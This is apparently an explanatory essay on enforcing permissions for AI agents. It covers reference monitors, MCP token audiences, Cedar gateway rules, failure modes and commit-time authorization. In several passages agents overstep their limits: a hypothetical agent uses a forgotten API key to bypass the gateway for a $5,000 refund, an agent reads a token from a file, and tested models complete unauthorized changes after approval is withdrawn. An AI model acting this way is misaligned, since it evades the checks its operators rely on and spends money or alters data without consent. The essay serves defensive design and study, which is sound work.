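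Software has many more entrances than a nuclear warhead. The same file may be accessible through a web page, an API, a command-line tool, a backup system and an administrator's console, and a programmer can add another in an afternoon. Data can also be copied. A permissive action link (PAL) stays with a stolen warhead, but someone who steals a database backup may get all the data without the check that guarded the original.

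Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, expected permissions to change so often that the programs for editing them would probably have to go inside the protected core. The code also changes constantly, and each update could invalidate an earlier analysis of it. Anderson was especially concerned about maintenance by manufacturers, because an insider could use it to add a "trap door", a hidden way to switch off the controls.

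Remote administration creates another weakness. An attacker needs tools and the weapon itself to cut around a PAL, but may need only an administrator's password and a network connection to change a permission table. The monitor will then enforce the attacker's rules.

It is also much harder to estimate how long a software check will hold. We can calculate how long it would take to try every PAL code, as Saltzer and Schroeder did for four-letter passwords, which have 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. But many software checks have no code or password to guess. An attacker has to find a programming mistake or wait for a hardware failure, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

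### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor with all of Anderson's properties can't enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out a limit for monitors that observe a program's steps as it runs and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are both monitors of this kind. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done in a different run.

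Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose violation always shows up after some finite number of steps and can't be repaired by anything that follows. Let Ψ be the set of all possible executions, finite or infinite, and let Γ be the set of executions that obey the rule. Write σ[..i] for the first *i* steps of an execution σ, and σ[..i]τ for those steps followed by an execution τ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every σ:

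σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ ∈ Ψ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, if σ breaks the rule, there is some step *i* after which every possible continuation also breaks it.

The limit follows from three conditions, which together imply the formula. The monitor sees one execution, so the rule must depend only on that execution. The program might halt at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that a later step will make it acceptable. If the monitor rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

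Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether a read has happened. Suppose the program's steps are Send, FileRead, Send. The monitor allows the first message because no read has happened. It allows the read and records it, then stops the program before the second message. Here *i* is 3 because the third step would break the rule and no later step could undo that.

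A monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. If a customer pays and the seller's program then waits forever, that execution breaks the rule, but not at any particular step. Even after a million steps of waiting, the next step could still be the service. For every *i* there is a continuation τ that satisfies the rule, so the formula fails. Stopping the program would only guarantee that the customer never gets the service. A monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after a payment the program does nothing except serve that customer, but the program could obey that rule by doing nothing at all.

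A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule might say that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file. The monitor can detect a violation once the ten seconds have passed, but it cannot prevent one by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's theory to account for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

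The theorem doesn't rule out enforcing ordinary permissions with a monitor. Access control is a safety property, because an execution breaks an access rule at the moment a subject attempts an operation that the table doesn't allow. Several monitors can also work together to enforce all of their rules at once.

Secrecy is harder to enforce because whether a message reveals a file's contents can depend on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor watching a single run cannot observe that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages. The ban also works only if the monitor detects every operation that sends something. Schneider warns that a system may have many such operations, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Overlooking one leaves the same kind of hole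 as the restore tool did.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor with more control over a program can enforce more policies. *More Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions while letting the program continue, or insert actions of their own.

Such a monitor could enforce the payment rule by delaying the payment. Suppose the program's steps are pay, browse, serve. The monitor withholds the payment and the browsing until the program is about to provide the service, then releases all three steps in their original order. If the service never comes, the payment never takes effect. The rule isn't a safety property, because a payment alone breaks it but the same payment followed by the service obeys it. The monitor can still enforce the rule because it doesn't have to decide whether to allow the payment when the program first attempts it. Railway's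 48-hour hold on volume deletions is a similar delay.

The monitor can stop a payment from going through without the service, but it still can't make the seller provide the service. Holding actions back also fails if the program needs an immediate answer. A shop that waits for the bank's receipt before serving the customer would wait forever, because the monitor is holding the payment that would produce the receipt.

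### Rushby's criticism of the security kernel

Anderson's report led to the security kernel, a small core of the operating system that contains the reference monitor and the other security functions. If designers could prove the kernel secure, they could ignore the rest of the software. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that practical systems had not achieved this.

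His simplest example is a spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. Military kernels stopped a program with a high classification from changing files with a lower one, because the change could leak secrets. If the queued documents all had the highest classification, ordinary users couldn't check on their own print jobs. So designers gave each document its owner's classification and gave the spooler the highest one so it could read them all. But then the spooler couldn't delete a document after printing it, because deleting a file with a lower classification counts as changing it. The usual solution was to make the spooler a "trusted process", allowed to break the kernel's rule.

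Backup programs and parts of the network software also needed exemptions. The worst case was the ACCAT Guard, a system for passing messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. A human officer had to approve messages sent to the less classified computer. The Guard ran on KSOS, a kernel that allowed information to flow only from lower to higher classifications, so the Guard's trusted processes existed to bypass that restriction. Verifying them took far more resources than planned.

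This is consistent with Anderson, who had already said that exempt programs count as part of the security mechanism. Rushby argued that there were many of these programs and that they did the difficult work. He saw no justification for calling such systems verified, because there was no theory of how to combine a proof about the kernel with proofs about the exempt programs.

He proposed starting with a design in which each component has its own computer, connected to the others only by specified cables. A file server enforces the rules about files. A print server deletes finished jobs through a file-server service built for that purpose, so it needs no general exemption from those rules. If separate computers are too expensive, a "separation kernel" can run all the components on one machine. The kernel isolates each component and provides only the specified connections, but it contains no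 rules about who may read what.

To verify that components are isolated, Rushby suggested cutting the connections between them on paper. If two components communicate through a shared object X, the designer replaces it with X1 for one component and X2 for the other. If a proof then shows that the components are completely isolated, X was the only connection between them.

A working example, the British Secure User Environment, occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It stayed this small by running a small, fixed set of programs, each of which ran until it yielded the processor. It also excluded direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without passing through the protection hardware. Such severe limits would hardly be practical on a general-purpose computer, and Rushby recommended the approach mainly for small, single-purpose systems.

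In this design, someone still has to do the difficult work of specifying what the print server may ask of the file server and verifying that both are secure. Rushby expected sceptics to object that the components interact too much to study separately. He replied that a conventional kernel has the same interactions but makes them harder to see.

Rushby's 1984 paper went further and recommended a separate monitor for each type of resource. He argued that a single monitor controlling only reads and writes would not be enough, using the example of a filing clerk who looks after unclassified folders. A guard lets a clerk with a secret clearance fetch these folders because he is cleared to read them. The cleared clerk asks the filing clerk for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders, in that order. The guard allows each request, but the numbers, read as positions in the alphabet,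 spell ENIGMA, so the unclassified filing clerk now has a secret word that he can write down and pass on. The guard can't prevent this by checking clearances. The filing clerk has to be trusted too, so Rushby thought it best to put the check where the filing clerk works and design it around the requests he receives.

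## How do APIs and gateways check a request without trusting the caller?

An AI agent usually reaches a protected resource over a network, often through programs run by several companies, and the service that protects the resource receives only a message. It therefore has to base its check on things the sender can't forge or alter, such as a token signed by a trusted server and rules stored where the sender can't change them.

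Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer reports a broken lamp, and the model proposes a $450 refund. The model has only produced text that names a tool and its arguments, so no money has moved yet. The harness turns this text into a request and sends it with a token. An enforcement point receives the request and queries a decision point, which checks whether the rules allow it. If they do, the enforcement point forwards the request to the refund service. Otherwise, it returns an error.

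### Who blocks and who decides

*Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these roles the policy enforcement point (PEP) and the policy decision point (PDP). "Zero trust" means that where a request comes from is no reason to trust it. A request from a computer inside the shop's own network gets the same checks on who is using the computer and what they may do as a request from outside. NIST divides the decision point into an engine that makes the decision and an administrator that carries it out by telling the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

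This split lets a company keep one set of rules for many enforcement points and change a rule without rewriting the services behind them. But an enforcement point that can't reach its decision point has no decision to enforce.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells both an enforcement point and a decision point for agents. In its *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, agents call their tools through AgentCore Gateway, which enforces the decisions of a rules engine called Policy.

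### A token made for one server

The agent's software needs a token to use the gateway. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Railway's server for agents also uses, describes how to get one in *Authorization* (2026). The client sends requests for the agent, the tool server receives them, and a separate authorization server issues the tokens.

The client first sends a request without a token, and the tool server rejects it with the status code 401. The response includes where to find the authorization server's address and can also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request needs. The client then opens a browser page where the user approves the access, and the authorization server returns a short code that the client exchanges for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the client created beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. The client then attaches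 the token to every request.

The tool server must validate the token on every request and check that the authorization server issued it for that tool server. If the token has expired or is otherwise invalid, the server returns 401. If the token is valid but lacks a necessary scope, the server should return 403.

Suppose the shop's employees also use a calendar tool from an outside supplier, and the shop's authorization server issues tokens for both tools. The calendar server receives a genuine token whenever an employee opens the calendar. If the refund server accepted any genuine token, the supplier, or anyone who had broken into its computers, could send the refund server an employee's calendar token and act as that employee. To prevent this, the authorization server records in each token which server it is meant for, called the token's audience. The refund server then rejects a calendar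 token even though its signature is valid.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server from passing the client's token on to another company's API. The tool server must get a separate token for that API. Otherwise the API would have to accept tokens issued for a different server, which the audience check is meant to prevent.

These duties leave large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the audience check depends on an authorization server that can record the audience. A tool server that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, meaning settings on the machine where it runs, instead of using this process. If the agent can run commands on that machine, it may be able to read those credentials, much as PocketOS's agent read a token from a file. A thief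 can also use a stolen token until it expires, so the standard recommends short lifetimes.

A 403 response should list the missing scopes, and a client acting for a user should then request a token that includes them. This way of gaining more access is reasonable if the user reads the approval page, but much less so if they have already clicked through twenty such pages that day.

Scopes are also too broad for the shop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes MCP's scopes as coarse-grained. A scope might allow refunds in general, but the shop wants to allow only refunds up to $500, so it needs a rule that checks the amount.

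### A refund rule with a limit

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. The shop's rule could look like this, with the gateway's full identifier shortened:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Orders___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
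  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The principal is whoever the token identifies. The first three lines inside the brackets limit the rule to signed-in users, the refund tool and one gateway. The conditions require a token that gives the user's role as "support" and a refund of no more than 500 whole dollars.

According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway checks a call against such a rule by taking the user's identity and role from the token, the action from the tool's name, and the amount from the tool's arguments. For the broken lamp, the role is "support" and the amount is 450. Every condition holds, so the rule permits the call and the gateway forwards it to the refund service.

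If the model proposes a $600 refund with the same token, the amount fails the last condition, so the permit rule doesn't apply. No other rule permits the call, so Cedar refuses it. The agent gets an error, and the refund service never receives the request. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this policy of refusing any request that no rule permits, now called default deny.

Cedar also has forbid rules, which always override permit rules, regardless of the sequence in which the engine evaluates them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of forbidding refunds more than 90 days after the order. If the shop adds that rule, the gateway will refuse a $450 refund on a four-month-old order, even though the permit rule still matches.

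This precedence lets a security team add a prohibition without first reading every permission other teams wrote. AWS notes that in an emergency, a single forbid rule with no conditions stops all tool calls through the gateway. The drawback is that if a badly written prohibition blocks a legitimate request, no permission can override it. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they deny every refund to a gold customer.

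### Facts that come from the agent

The role in the shop's rule comes from a signed token, so the model can't change it. The model does supply the amount, which is safe here because the rule checks the same amount that the refund service pays. If the model writes 450, the service pays $450, so the limit holds whether or not the customer deserves the money.

The 90-day rule is weaker because the order date, which the model also supplies in AWS's example, describes something that has already happened and so can be false. If the model gives last Tuesday's date for a two-year-old order, the forbid rule doesn't match and the refund goes through. AWS writes that the policy layer rejects unexpected arguments deterministically, but it does so only when the value is forbidden, and a false date can have an allowed value. To enforce the rule properly, the refund service should look up the date in its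 own records. Alternatively, the shop could do the lookup in an interceptor, which AWS describes as custom code that runs before the gateway calls a service.

Cedar considers one request at a time, as InfoQ (2026) points out, so a rule that allows one $450 refund also allows ten in a row. AWS has since added Dogwood, a policy language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and can also take earlier events into account. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists keeping a running total under a budget as one of Dogwood's uses.

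However, Dogwood counts events within a session. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the customer's application sends the session's identifier with each request, and the gateway ties it to the caller's authenticated identity. This should stop one user from adding to another user's session. But if the agent's harness chooses the identifier, it can presumably reset the total by starting a new session. A shop that wants a daily limit on refunds would do better to keep the total in the refund service, which handles every payment.

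### The service behind the gateway

AWS describes its gateway as a "single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but it also says enforcement applies to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so the description holds only for that traffic.

Suppose the refund service existed before the shop bought the gateway. It has its own network address and accepts an API key that is still in an old configuration file on the agent's machine. The agent finds the key and sends a request for a $5,000 refund directly to the service. The service checks the key, which is genuine, and pays. The Cedar rule is correct and intact, but the policy engine never received the request, and the gateway's log has no record of the payment.

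The shop could close this route by cancelling the old key and accepting only a credential the gateway holds. It could also block network connections from anywhere except the gateway. The most robust fix is for the refund service to enforce the $500 limit itself, because the limit would then cover even routes the shop has forgotten.

Putting a cloud function behind a gateway does not automatically block other ways to call the function. AWS explains that an administrator gives the gateway's own account permission to run the function. This doesn't withdraw permission from other accounts that already have it. Customers can also restrict who may call the gateway, and AWS gives the example of limiting callers to a particular private network. But that restriction doesn't affect the agent in this example, because it doesn't go through the gateway.

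AWS argues for putting the rules in a gateway instead of in each service, because checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit, and one team may forget a check that another remembers. A company with fifty tools would struggle without some central list of rules. But the two arrangements can be combined, with the gateway holding the rules that apply to every tool and the refund service enforcing the few limits that would be expensive to get wrong.

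Some traffic passes through the gateway without a policy check. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* says policies apply only to MCP tools and the gateway always allows MCP prompts and resources. In MCP, a resource is data that a server offers for reading, such as a document. If the shop published its customer records as MCP resources, default deny would not protect them.

The gateway also blocks nothing in log-only mode, which records what the rules would have decided. This mode is useful for testing new rules on real traffic, but a company could easily mistake logged denials for blocked requests. Log-only is the default in an experimental AWS component for setting up gateways in code.

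### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A broker prevents an agent from misusing a resource's credential by keeping the credential itself and attaching it to a request only after the request has passed the check. AgentCore Gateway can act as this kind of program. The agent presents a token that is valid only for the gateway. If the rules allow the call, the gateway retrieves a different credential from secure storage and uses it to call the refund service. The agent never has a credential that the refund service accepts.

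A broker would have helped at PocketOS only if it had held the sole copy of the Railway token, because a broker can't control the use of other copies stored in files.

Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that use brokers. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. SUDP is stricter because it ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. The broker checks the approval, then performs the matching operation. If the user approved a $450 refund on one order, a request for $600 or for a different order would not match.

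A broker that holds the credentials for fifty services is an attractive target. It can also become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Suppose the refund service accepts every request from the gateway, and the gateway doesn't check which employee's agent is calling. A warehouse worker's agent could then issue refunds with the gateway's authority. AWS lists a version of this among common mistakes: if the user's identity is lost along the way, the service can't apply that user's limits, and every call runs with the agent's permissions.

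Some MCP tool servers pass requests on to another company's API and use one fixed identity there for all their clients. MCP requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding it to that company's authorization server. Otherwise, an attacker's client could benefit from consent the user gave to a different client.

### Asking the resource's owner

Some decisions depend on facts that neither the agent's software nor a general gateway has. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system for running agents that sends such questions to an outside authority, which can be the owner of the resource. KAIJU runs a tool only if the call passes three checks:

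t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

Here *t* is the tool, *p* its parameters and *u* the user. *S* is the list of tools the agent may use. *I* is the impact of the call, which the tool's author sets at 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The person or program that starts the task sets a ceiling σ on the impact, and the tool may have its own cap, *c*. The model can't set any of these values. *C* is the outside authority's answer.

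Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a file, but the ceiling for the task is 1. Deletion has an impact of 2, which is too high regardless of any cap, so KAIJU blocks the call without contacting anyone. In the paper's other example, an agent wants to fly a drone into a particular zone. If the call passes the first two checks, KAIJU sends the tool's name, the zone and the user's name to the outside authority. The authority replies that the zone is outside authorized airspace, and KAIJU blocks the flight.

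With this arrangement, the agent's software doesn't need a map of the airspace, and the owner can change the map without updating the agent. But the owner only supplies the decision, and the enforcement point is still in the software that runs the agent. If that software has a bug, or if the agent can run a command that reaches the drone's controls directly, the drone can move without the owner's decision. The arrangement would be much stronger if the drone's controller requested that decision itself before moving the drone.

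Guerin and Guerin argue that no single compromise can defeat all three checks at once. That is plausible when a prompt is manipulated or an outside authority wrongly allows the request, because the remaining checks still apply. But someone who gains control of the program that evaluates the checks can defeat all three.

They also hide the reason for a refusal from the model by returning the same generic error for a blocked call as for a broken tool, so the model can't use refusals to work out the limits of the policy. In MCP, by contrast, the server lists the missing scopes. But KAIJU also responds to failed calls by having a model try different parameters or another tool. These retries still reveal which attempts succeed, which is enough to search for a gap by trial and error. The experiments compared speed and task completion over 40 queries, so they don't show how well the checks withstand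 an attack.

### How a restriction gets lost

A system can permit something the user didn't, even when every component works correctly. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with email. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system records both the summary and the recipient in its policy. It then issues a credential for the mail service, but the credential can only express a general permission to send mail. The agent uses it to send the summary to Bob. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message. The system lost the restriction to Alice when it turned the policy into a credential, so the mail service can't detect the violation by checking the credential's signature.

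Zhou and Zhang give a condition that a faithful implementation has to meet:

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

*P* is the policy that the user approved, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it allows. *M(P)* consists of the credentials and enforcement rules that the system uses to implement the policy, and 𝓔(M(P)) is everything they make possible. The system may describe an effect in different terms from the policy, such as an email address instead of a person, so α translates the real effects into the policy's terms. The condition requires that the policy allow everything the implementation makes possible.

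In the email example, ⟦P⟧ contains one kind of effect, sending the summary to Alice. The general credential also lets the agent send the summary to Bob or send Alice something else. Those effects lie outside ⟦P⟧, so the implementation fails the condition even if the agent never sends either message. To fix this, the mail service could also check the recipient and content, or a gateway could check them before the request reaches the service.

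The condition still holds when a rule is stricter than the policy it enforces. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule that follows it only allows amounts below $500. The rule therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the policy permits, but it doesn't allow anything the policy forbids.

Editing a rule can accidentally allow requests that it should refuse. In an example from AWS, a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Someone then changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule would have refused. AWS's analysis tool can detect this automatically because Cedar rules are simple enough to translate into mathematical formulas and compare.

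The tool can also find rules that permit everything or contradict themselves, which helps when a model has drafted the rule from an English description. But it can't check whether a consistent rule is the one the administrator wanted. If the model writes 5,000 where the administrator said 500, the tool won't flag the rule, and a person has to catch the error.

Zhou and Zhang say that software can check their condition if the policies and the descriptions of each tool's effects are simple enough, the translation α doesn't omit any real effects, and the agent has no unmonitored route to the resource. If the shop's controls leave the forgotten API key usable, the agent has such a route, and 𝓔(M(P)) includes $5,000 refunds no matter how carefully the Cedar rule is written. The tool descriptions can also go out of date. If a tool starts sending data to an outside company but keeps the same name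 and arguments, a rule based on those will still allow it.

### When the check itself breaks

An enforcement point needs a default for when it can't get a decision. It can fail closed, refusing every request until the decision point recovers, or fail open, letting every request through.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how disruptive refusing requests can be. Google checks API requests with a program called Service Control, which enforces policies such as quotas (limits on how much each customer may use). According to Google's incident report, as excerpted by Willison (2025), Google had added code to Service Control that lacked proper error handling. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so the gradual rollout never tested it.

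At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten, according to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a booking-software company. They then prepared a "red-button" to turn off the faulty part.

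According to ilert, an incident-management company, Google deployed the switch at 11:30. Most regions stabilised within two hours, but one in the central United States took longer because waiting programs kept retrying and strained the infrastructure. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the outside companies affected.

Google's customers received errors because the program that should have checked their requests wasn't running, not because anyone had decided to refuse them. A gateway for agents could fail in the same way, and central rules make the damage wider. Because forbid rules take precedence, one mistaken forbid rule without conditions would stop every tool behind an AgentCore gateway, just as a crash would.

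Whether a check should fail open depends on what it protects. If only the quota check is broken, letting requests through for an hour may use up some of the provider's computing capacity. If the permission check is broken, letting requests through may give strangers access to customers' files, and restarting the check won't undo the disclosure. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the check, which may be easier than getting a forbidden request past it. If the check fails closed, attackers who crash it can stop the service but don't gain access to it.

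KAIJU fails closed, meaning it blocks a call if the outside authority doesn't answer in time. That default is sensible for an office with a good connection but harder to accept at a site that may be without one for days.

Suppose an agent operates the valves at a remote pumping station, and a storm cuts the link to the company's decision point. If the valve controller fails closed, the agent can't open a valve to relieve a flood. If it fails open, anyone who can reach the controller can operate every valve, and an attacker can cause this by cutting the cable. The company could choose separately for each operation, for example by allowing the agent only to read water levels and open the relief valve during an outage, but it would have to work out those exceptions in advance.

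The company could also put a decision point at the station. KAIJU's outside authority can run on the same machine as the agent, where Guerin and Guerin say it adds less than a millisecond. The check would then keep working if the link failed, but it would apply the last rules the station received. It would also need protection from the people and programs on site, including the agent on the same machine.

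Signed tokens offer more limited independence. A controller that already has the authorization server's public key can verify a token's signature without a connection and accept the token until it expires. A one-hour token would expire early in the storm. A one-week token would probably outlast the storm, but a thief could also use it for a week. American commanders faced a similar choice about whether to release PAL codes to distant sites in advance.

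## What if approval is withdrawn before the action takes effect?

A valve controller that accepts a one-week token will accept it all week, even if the company withdraws the agent's permission on the second day. If the controller has a working link to the company, it can check the permission before opening the valve. This shortens the time that a withdrawn permission keeps working but doesn't eliminate it, because someone could withdraw the permission just after the check and before the valve opens.

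Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it were still true.

### Why agents widen the gap

Conventional software often acts within a fraction of a second after it checks. An agent can take several seconds to act after reading a page or a record, because the model has to decide what to do. It may also retry a failed request, wait hours for a person's approval, or delegate work to another agent, which, as Zhou and Zhang point out, can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan.

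In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, that each needed at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 could go wrong because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was planning and $700 by the time it clicked. Other tests moved buttons or let login codes expire, and every agent failed on at least one type of change.

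Checks on the agent's side can narrow the gap. Jiang and colleagues monitored the page during planning and cancelled the click if anything relevant had changed, which cut the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They couldn't close it because a browser gives an agent no way to freeze a page. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls and cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, but their three defences together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The ticket seller could close the gap by accepting a maximum price with each order and comparing it with the real price when making the sale.

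Agents that work at the same time can also invalidate each other's permissions. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each try to transfer 1 more. Each transfer is checked against the total of 9, so both are allowed and the total reaches 11.

Peng and Wu then ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. When a program looked up the total and passed it to Cedar, the policy language in AWS's gateway, about 81 transfers went through on average. Cedar applied the rule correctly each time, but to an outdated total. When the check and the transfer formed one indivisible step, exactly 50 went through.

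### Five conditions at the commit point

The commit point is the last moment when a system can still prevent an action's lasting effect. A check there must be atomic with the effect, meaning nothing can change between the two. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, checking the approval, writing the change and then releasing the lock. A withdrawal then takes effect either before the check, in which case the database refuses the change, or after the write.

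Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out what this check should cover and calls the result commit-time authorization. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42. The ticket service should write the change only if these conditions hold at that moment:

- The grant is live. Someone with the power to approve the change has approved it and has not withdrawn the approval.
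- The premises are current. The facts behind the approval, such as the version of the ticket that the approver considered, are still true.
- The dependencies are finished. Any step that had to come first, such as a second review, is complete.
- The approval is bound to this exact effect. It names the same ticket, operation and content as the request, so an approval for ticket 42 does not cover ticket 99.
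- The path is eligible. Nobody has cancelled the agent or the branch of work that is sending the request.

Some changes have no earlier steps or special path to check, but every change needs a live grant and an exact binding.

Many services already make one atomic check, refusing a write if the record has changed since the requester read it. This check doesn't cover whether the write is still approved. If the owner withdraws approval and nobody edits the record, its version still matches and the service makes the change.

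### Approvals 3 and 4

Checking each condition separately is not enough either. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version and then revokes it, but never revokes approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
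| Approval 3 | Yes | No, the owner gave it for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes |

If the check only requires a "yes" somewhere in each column, it will combine the live grant from approval 3 with the current version from approval 4 and let the agent change the ticket. Both facts are correct and current, but the owner has no live approval for a change to version 8, because the only person who considered that version withdrew their approval.

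The difference lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let *J* be an approval with its supporting evidence and *s* one of the conditions. The careless check requires only

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

which means that every condition has some approval that meets it. Commit-time authorization requires

∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

which means that a single approval meets every condition.

This mistake is easy to make when one service records approvals and another tracks ticket versions, because each service's records can be correct on their own. Santos-Grueiro gives each approval's set of evidence an identifier and requires every piece of evidence to include that identifier. The version-8 evidence has the identifier for approval 4's set, so nobody can attach it to approval 3.

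If the owner had left approval 4 in force, the change should go ahead even though approval 3 is out of date. A service that checked only the approval the agent presented might refuse the change. Commit-time authorization lets the service consider several approvals and allow the change if one of them is complete.

### When different services hold the approval and the data

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, sits in front of the protected resource. It collects signed statements from the services that own the relevant facts and looks for one complete justification. The agent can carry approval identifiers, but it can't issue or alter the evidence. CommitGate's answer is provisional, and the resource must validate the authority again as part of the write.

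A lock on the ticket database can't stop the approval service from changing its own records, so the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change.

A reservation can outlive the approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service would still have accepted the reservation at tick 12. If a reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the ticket service can accept it up to τ + 2ε after it is issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. To make withdrawal immediate, the services would have to be able to cancel reservations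 or coordinate every write.

In tests with separate approval and ticket services, requiring a reservation stopped changes that an ordinary recheck let through. When the owner withdrew approval after a final recheck but before the write, the change went through in all 15 runs with an ordinary recheck and in none with CommitGate. The withdrawal always came before the approval service issued a reservation, so these runs didn't test the period in which a reservation can outlive its approval.

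A resource can get the same result without CommitGate by making the full check itself. In another set of tests, a resource that did this and one behind CommitGate refused the same 12 unauthorized changes and allowed all 12 authorized ones.

### Seventeen flaws in released products

To find evidence that such failures happen outside a laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected public security advisories about flaws that vendors had since fixed. Seventeen advisories met his criteria, all for OpenClaw, Cursor or Claude Code, which run coding or general-purpose agents.

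In five cases, an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve a command that ran a script, and OpenClaw would still run the command after someone had rewritten the script. In another case, OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

In the other twelve cases, nothing changed, because the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor's installation dialog showed a command but hid its arguments. If a branch's name matched the identifier of the earlier version a user had approved, Claude Code could install the branch's latest code instead. Preventing these cases required binding the approval to the exact effect. A faster recheck would not have helped, because the approval's validity had not changed.

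Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection can't show how common such flaws are. None of the advisories involved combining evidence from two approvals, a failure that has appeared only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed.

### Telling the model that approval has gone

A model that learned of every withdrawal might stop on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to simulated services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions failed. Depending on the run, the model received a notice, a tool for checking the status, or no signal at all.

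The table shows the number of runs in which the model finished the task by making an unauthorized change, with no check at the resource to stop it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
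| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the requests.

The first column is not evidence of disobedience. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the model could read would have revealed the change in approval, so finishing the task was bound to count as unauthorized. In the other 14, the model could have found out by checking again, but GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 and Gemma in 13.

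A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but it has to arrive before the model sends its final request. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent that request together with the preparatory one, so no notice could reach it in time. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

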